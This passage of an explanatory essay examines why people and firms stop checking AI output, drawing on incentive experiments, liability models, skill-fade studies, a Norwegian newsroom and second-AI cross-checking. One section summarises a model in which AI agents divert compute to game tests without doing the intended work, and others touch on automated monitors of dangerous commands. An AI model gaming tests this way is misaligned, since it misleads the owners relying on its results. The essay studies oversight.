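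The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing old AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss. Planting errors doesn't make careful checking cheaper, so the employer still has no reason to pay for a check that prevents less than $5 in losses.

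In the theory, people check only for money, but a doctor or lawyer may also check out of duty or fear of losing a licence. Knowledge at Wharton, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's work, argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It adds that some organizations may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

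*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that how people are paid affects how much they rely on AI. In the experiment, 180 participants had up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p for each correct answer they had worked out themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for working out the answer when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn up to £1.80. The third group's bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results, but the second group's bonus led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy.

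Their model explains why people might accept bad advice even if they know how reliable it is. In one example, a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing and the effort of working it out feels like losing 1p. If someone would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, they do better by accepting its answer, because the effort would raise their expected reward by only 0.9p. The experiment involved small sums and a very short task, though, and the AI's accuracy was the same for every group, so it didn't test whether it takes more money to motivate people as AI improves.

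An employer could test this explanation by planting errors and randomly varying the bonus for catching them. If reviewers catch many more errors as soon as the bonus rises, they already had the skill but lacked a reason to use it.

### Losses that fall on someone else

An employee who skips a check saves their own effort, while the employer bears much of the loss if something goes wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a job by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In their example, the employee gets 75% of jobs right, the AI gets 65% right, and the employer has nearly twice as much at stake as the employee. The table applies those values to a job that takes three units of effort by hand. The last row assumes an employee who is good at finding the AI's errors.

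| What the employee does | Chance of a correct result | Employee's payoff | Organization's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Gives it to the AI unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Gives it to the AI and checks well | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

An employee who checks well will choose to check, and the organization gains from the AI. An employee who is very bad at finding errors gets little from checking, so they hand the job to the AI without checking its work, which leaves the organization worse off than it was without AI. The organization can lose in this way even when employees are unbiased and judge correctly how good the AI is.

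People in this model also switch abruptly. With the same values, a very poor checker does the whole job by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort and gives all of it to the AI if it takes more. A slightly heavier workload could therefore end careful work suddenly, whereas habituation is gradual.

The illustration holds only if the AI is less accurate than the person. If the AI were more accurate, delegating to it without checking might suit the organization too. The organization could also make employees bear more of the loss, but Huang and colleagues find that neither better AI nor stronger incentives always leave the organization better off.

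A company can pass losses on in the same way. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper on the move towards artificial general intelligence, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while the cost of having people verify the result is hard to reduce. They point out that the first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, more of its work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify.

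Suppose a consultancy's AI writes a report for $10, and a $50 check would catch any error. One report in 20 contains an error that costs $2,000. The consultancy bears $400 of that, and its clients bear the rest.

| | Cost to the consultancy | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | $60 | $60 |
| Without the check | $30 | $110 |

Skipping the check saves the consultancy $30 a report but leaves everyone, taken together, $50 worse off. A rival that skips it can charge less, and if clients can't tell the difference, careful firms will lose business. Catalini and colleagues argue that unverified AI can spread through an economy this way, as firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

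If the AI's price falls from $10 to $1, skipping the check still saves $30, so cheaper AI doesn't directly change the choice in this example. But the consultancy can now produce many more reports with the same few people to check them. The consultancy then has to pay more for experienced reviewers, make clients wait or let some reports go out unchecked.

Competition can also encourage checking. Clients hurt by bad reports may pay more for verified ones, and an insurer may refuse to cover a firm that doesn't check. Catalini and colleagues expect trusted verification to become a commercial advantage. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often firms have dropped checks because their rivals did.

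*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, presents a second economic model, which gives a more complicated answer to whether companies verify too little. In the model, firms give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners don't want, such as scoring well on a test without doing the intended work. Diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and individual firms ignore their contribution to that risk.

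Rising wages offset some of the benefit of verification. When agents divert less, firms have more useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and because the agents care partly about profit, they then have less reason to avoid diversion. Pinter finds that people aren't necessarily better off if all firms simply spend more on verification. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

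Pinter's result applies to a whole economy, and "verification" there means controlling what agents do with their computing power, so it doesn't justify a single consultancy's decision to stop reading its reports. But it does show that we can't assume every extra dollar spent on checking would help just because outsiders bear losses.

Changes in liability law would help show whether firms skip checks because others bear the losses. If a new law made some firms pay for all the harm their AI caused, and those firms started checking more than similar firms using the same AI, they had probably checked less before because others bore some of the losses. To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher could look for firms that dropped a check soon after a rival did, without any new evidence about their own system.

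### Better AI and less effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". They made worse decisions than recruiters who had low-quality AI or none.

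The recruiters' results suggest that people adjust their effort to how good they think the AI is, and that they can adjust it too far. But comparing groups of recruiters doesn't show whether a recruiter improves on the AI. That requires comparing the recruiters' decisions with those the AI would have made alone. If the better AI did well alone, removing the recruiter might be a better remedy than getting them to pay more attention.

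The idea that giving AI too much authority can reduce human motivation is older than today's chatbots. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work on it by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. Drivers might stop checking their mirrors, for instance, and investors might do less research of their own.

More recent models differ on whether people have to misjudge the AI for this to happen. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a person who judges the AI correctly works at full effort until its reliability reaches a threshold, then suddenly cuts back because the extra effort is no longer worth it. If the person values avoiding the effort at a fifth of what it produces when the AI fails, the threshold is 80%. At 79% reliability they still work at full effort, but at 81% they do much less and overall productivity falls.

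Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more hopeful result because their worker can use the saved effort to complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always increases the total value of the work. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI lowers the total value. Correcting the worker's beliefs would help in this model, though it would change nothing in the other one.

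The results therefore depend largely on how reviewers use the time they save. Spending it on difficult cases may improve the organization's results overall, even if reviewers catch fewer errors in routine cases, but using it only to approve things faster just shortens the queue.

Neither model includes fatigue or boredom. A researcher could detect habituation by planting several errors at random points in each person's shift while keeping pay and the AI the same. If people miss more errors late in the shift and recover after a break, attention is the likely cause. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands came close to this design, but each tester saw only one planted command.

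### Skills that fade without practice

Rest and better pay won't help if checkers can no longer recognize an error. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera (colonoscopy) to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres where doctors had started using AI to help find adenomas. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each.

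The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the fall could have other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have put less effort into examinations without AI. Bauer notes that the paper carries a correction and that other researchers have contested whether AI caused the fall. The study justifies looking for skill loss elsewhere, though it is a poor basis for estimating how much skill people lose.

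Aviation has a longer record with automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a manual approach. Another study found that pilots who rely on automation keep their physical control skills better than the mental skills that manual flying requires. Checking AI output depends mostly on mental skills, so it may be more vulnerable to skill loss.

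Gan and Gan model an organization that uses people and an automated checker to find errors. While the automated checker works, improving it reduces the benefit of extra human skill, so the organization pays for less practice. In their example, practice stops when the checker is very good.

| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
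| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organization with the better checker isn't being careless. Even if the checker failed 5% of the time and people never regained their skill during a failure, it would detect about 95% of errors overall, compared with 86% for the other organization. In the model, people do regain their skill, which closes most of the gap within ten periods. The danger is greatest if serious errors occur during a failure, perhaps because the same unusual change causes both the AI and its checker to fail.

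Retraining after a failure takes time. If training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, the organization has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. It can respond the same day by accepting more false alarms during the failure, though this creates more work. In the illustration, if people flag 20% of good outputs instead of 5%, detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training.

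The model assumes that an automated checker replaces human expertise. But some tools make expertise more valuable, such as a scanner that shows faint details only a specialist can interpret. Organizations can also use simulations to replace lost practice.

Bauer reaches a more pessimistic result by assuming that people learn only when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, people have to handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay equally skilled. With Bauer's chosen values, that share is 75% in software development, where the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where it fails 10% of the time. Few organizations would keep an AI if people still had to do 92% of the work. But doctors and programmers can also learn from correct cases, old mistakes and exercises, so the real share is probably much lower.

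Some industries require regular practice. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, and separate tests check proficiency. An office could similarly give reviewers a few cases a month without AI and score their answers.

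Such a test could also show whether reviewers have lost skill or are poorly motivated. If they have plenty of time and a large reward for finding errors but still miss those they used to catch, they have probably lost the skill. If their performance recovers at once, the problem was more likely pay or attention.

### When the check no longer pays

An organization can also stop checking for the good reason that the AI's error rate has fallen below the break-even rate.

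*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides evidence for selective checking. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work.

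Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and assigns high confidence to 9,000 of them, of which 0.1% are wrong. Checking those 9,000 at $5 each costs $45,000. If reviewers catch 80% of the nine errors and each would have cost $500, they prevent $3,600 in losses. The organization does better to have them review the other 1,000 cases, or to find errors some other way.

This reasoning depends on a good estimate of the error rate, which ordinary supervision may not provide. Qi and Wang cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A doctor who accepts an AI's all-clear and orders no further tests may not discover that the AI was wrong. One who always orders tests will learn more but lose most of the benefit of the AI. Ordering extra tests for a small random sample of patients gives the hospital some of the missing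 evidence with fewer tests.

An organization that stopped for this reason should be able to produce an error rate, a detection rate and an estimate of losses, all calculated before it stopped checking. Its later behaviour is harder to fake than these figures. If it resumes checking when the vendor replaces the model or the stakes rise, it is probably using the figures to make decisions. If it cites them only to justify less checking, it is at least as likely to have stopped because of pressure to cut costs.

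### A newsroom where people still check everything

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, publishes about 200 new articles a day and asks an AI to suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second AI checks the suggestions, then a journalist checks those that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026 the second AI rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organizations what this checking costs.

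None had measured it, but an editor at the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende gave estimates. The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each. A reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and an editor spends another minute or two on it. Writing it by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missed point.

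Trattner argues that the check is cheap because the reporter has just written the full story and knows what the summary should contain. At $50 an hour, four minutes of checking costs $3.33. If one summary in ten needs a fix and the check catches 80% of those, checking pays for itself when a bad summary costs the paper more than about $42 in complaints, corrections or lost trust.

The newspaper also avoids most of the other reasons people stop checking. The reporter is responsible for the summary and would share the embarrassment of a mistake. Errors are common enough that the reporter has a reason to keep reading. And because the AI isn't allowed to write the paper's own stories, reporters keep practising the skills they use to check it.

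The evidence is limited. The times are one editor's estimates, and two of the three news organizations help fund Trattner's research centre. Reporters who often fix grammar could still miss a rare false statement. The editor reported "almost never hallucinations", but a colleague at the newspaper's parent company, Schibsted Media, called them surprisingly common in AI-generated content generally. Both could be right, because summarizing a finished story is easier than most tasks. Planting a few false statements in the summaries would show how carefully the reporters read them.

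The arrangement may also be hard to copy. An office worker who receives an AI-written market report usually hasn't done the research behind it, and would have to do much of it to know whether the report is right.

### Asking a second AI

Business users often check AI output by asking another AI. In a survey by Databox (2026), which sells business analytics software, this was the most common method, and 37% of business users had put the same question to a different AI in the previous 30 days. Only 23% had worked the answer out again from the original source, and 14% had done no checking. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the same habit among British business leaders. It draws on a survey by the research company GWI, in which 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

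A second AI can catch mistakes it doesn't share with the first, so Databox goes too far when it dismisses the method because "a second guess is not a check". Suppose an AI gets 200 of 10,000 answers wrong. If a second AI made completely unrelated mistakes, it would disagree with nearly all 200. If it repeated 60% of the first AI's mistakes, it would disagree with only 80. A manager would see the two AIs agree on the other 120 wrong answers and might trust them more than before, which Catalini and colleagues call false confidence.

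An AI check can be better than a human one. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A check that costs a few cents is also worth running even when errors are very rare. But Anthropic had measured how many commands the check and the testers each caught, while a manager who pastes a sales forecast into a second chatbot usually doesn't know what share of mistakes it would find.

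VG instead uses its second AI to remove poor suggestions before journalists see them. This saves journalists time without requiring them to trust the result. It could also make them less alert, because the suggestions they see contain fewer obvious mistakes.

Researchers could better understand why managers use a second AI by watching what they do when the two AIs disagree. A manager who goes to the original source is using the second AI to decide where to spend limited time. One who picks the more convenient answer, or asks a third AI, has probably given up on checking. That manager's staff would also get less practice at finding errors, so they would find it harder to notice if both AIs started making the same mistake.
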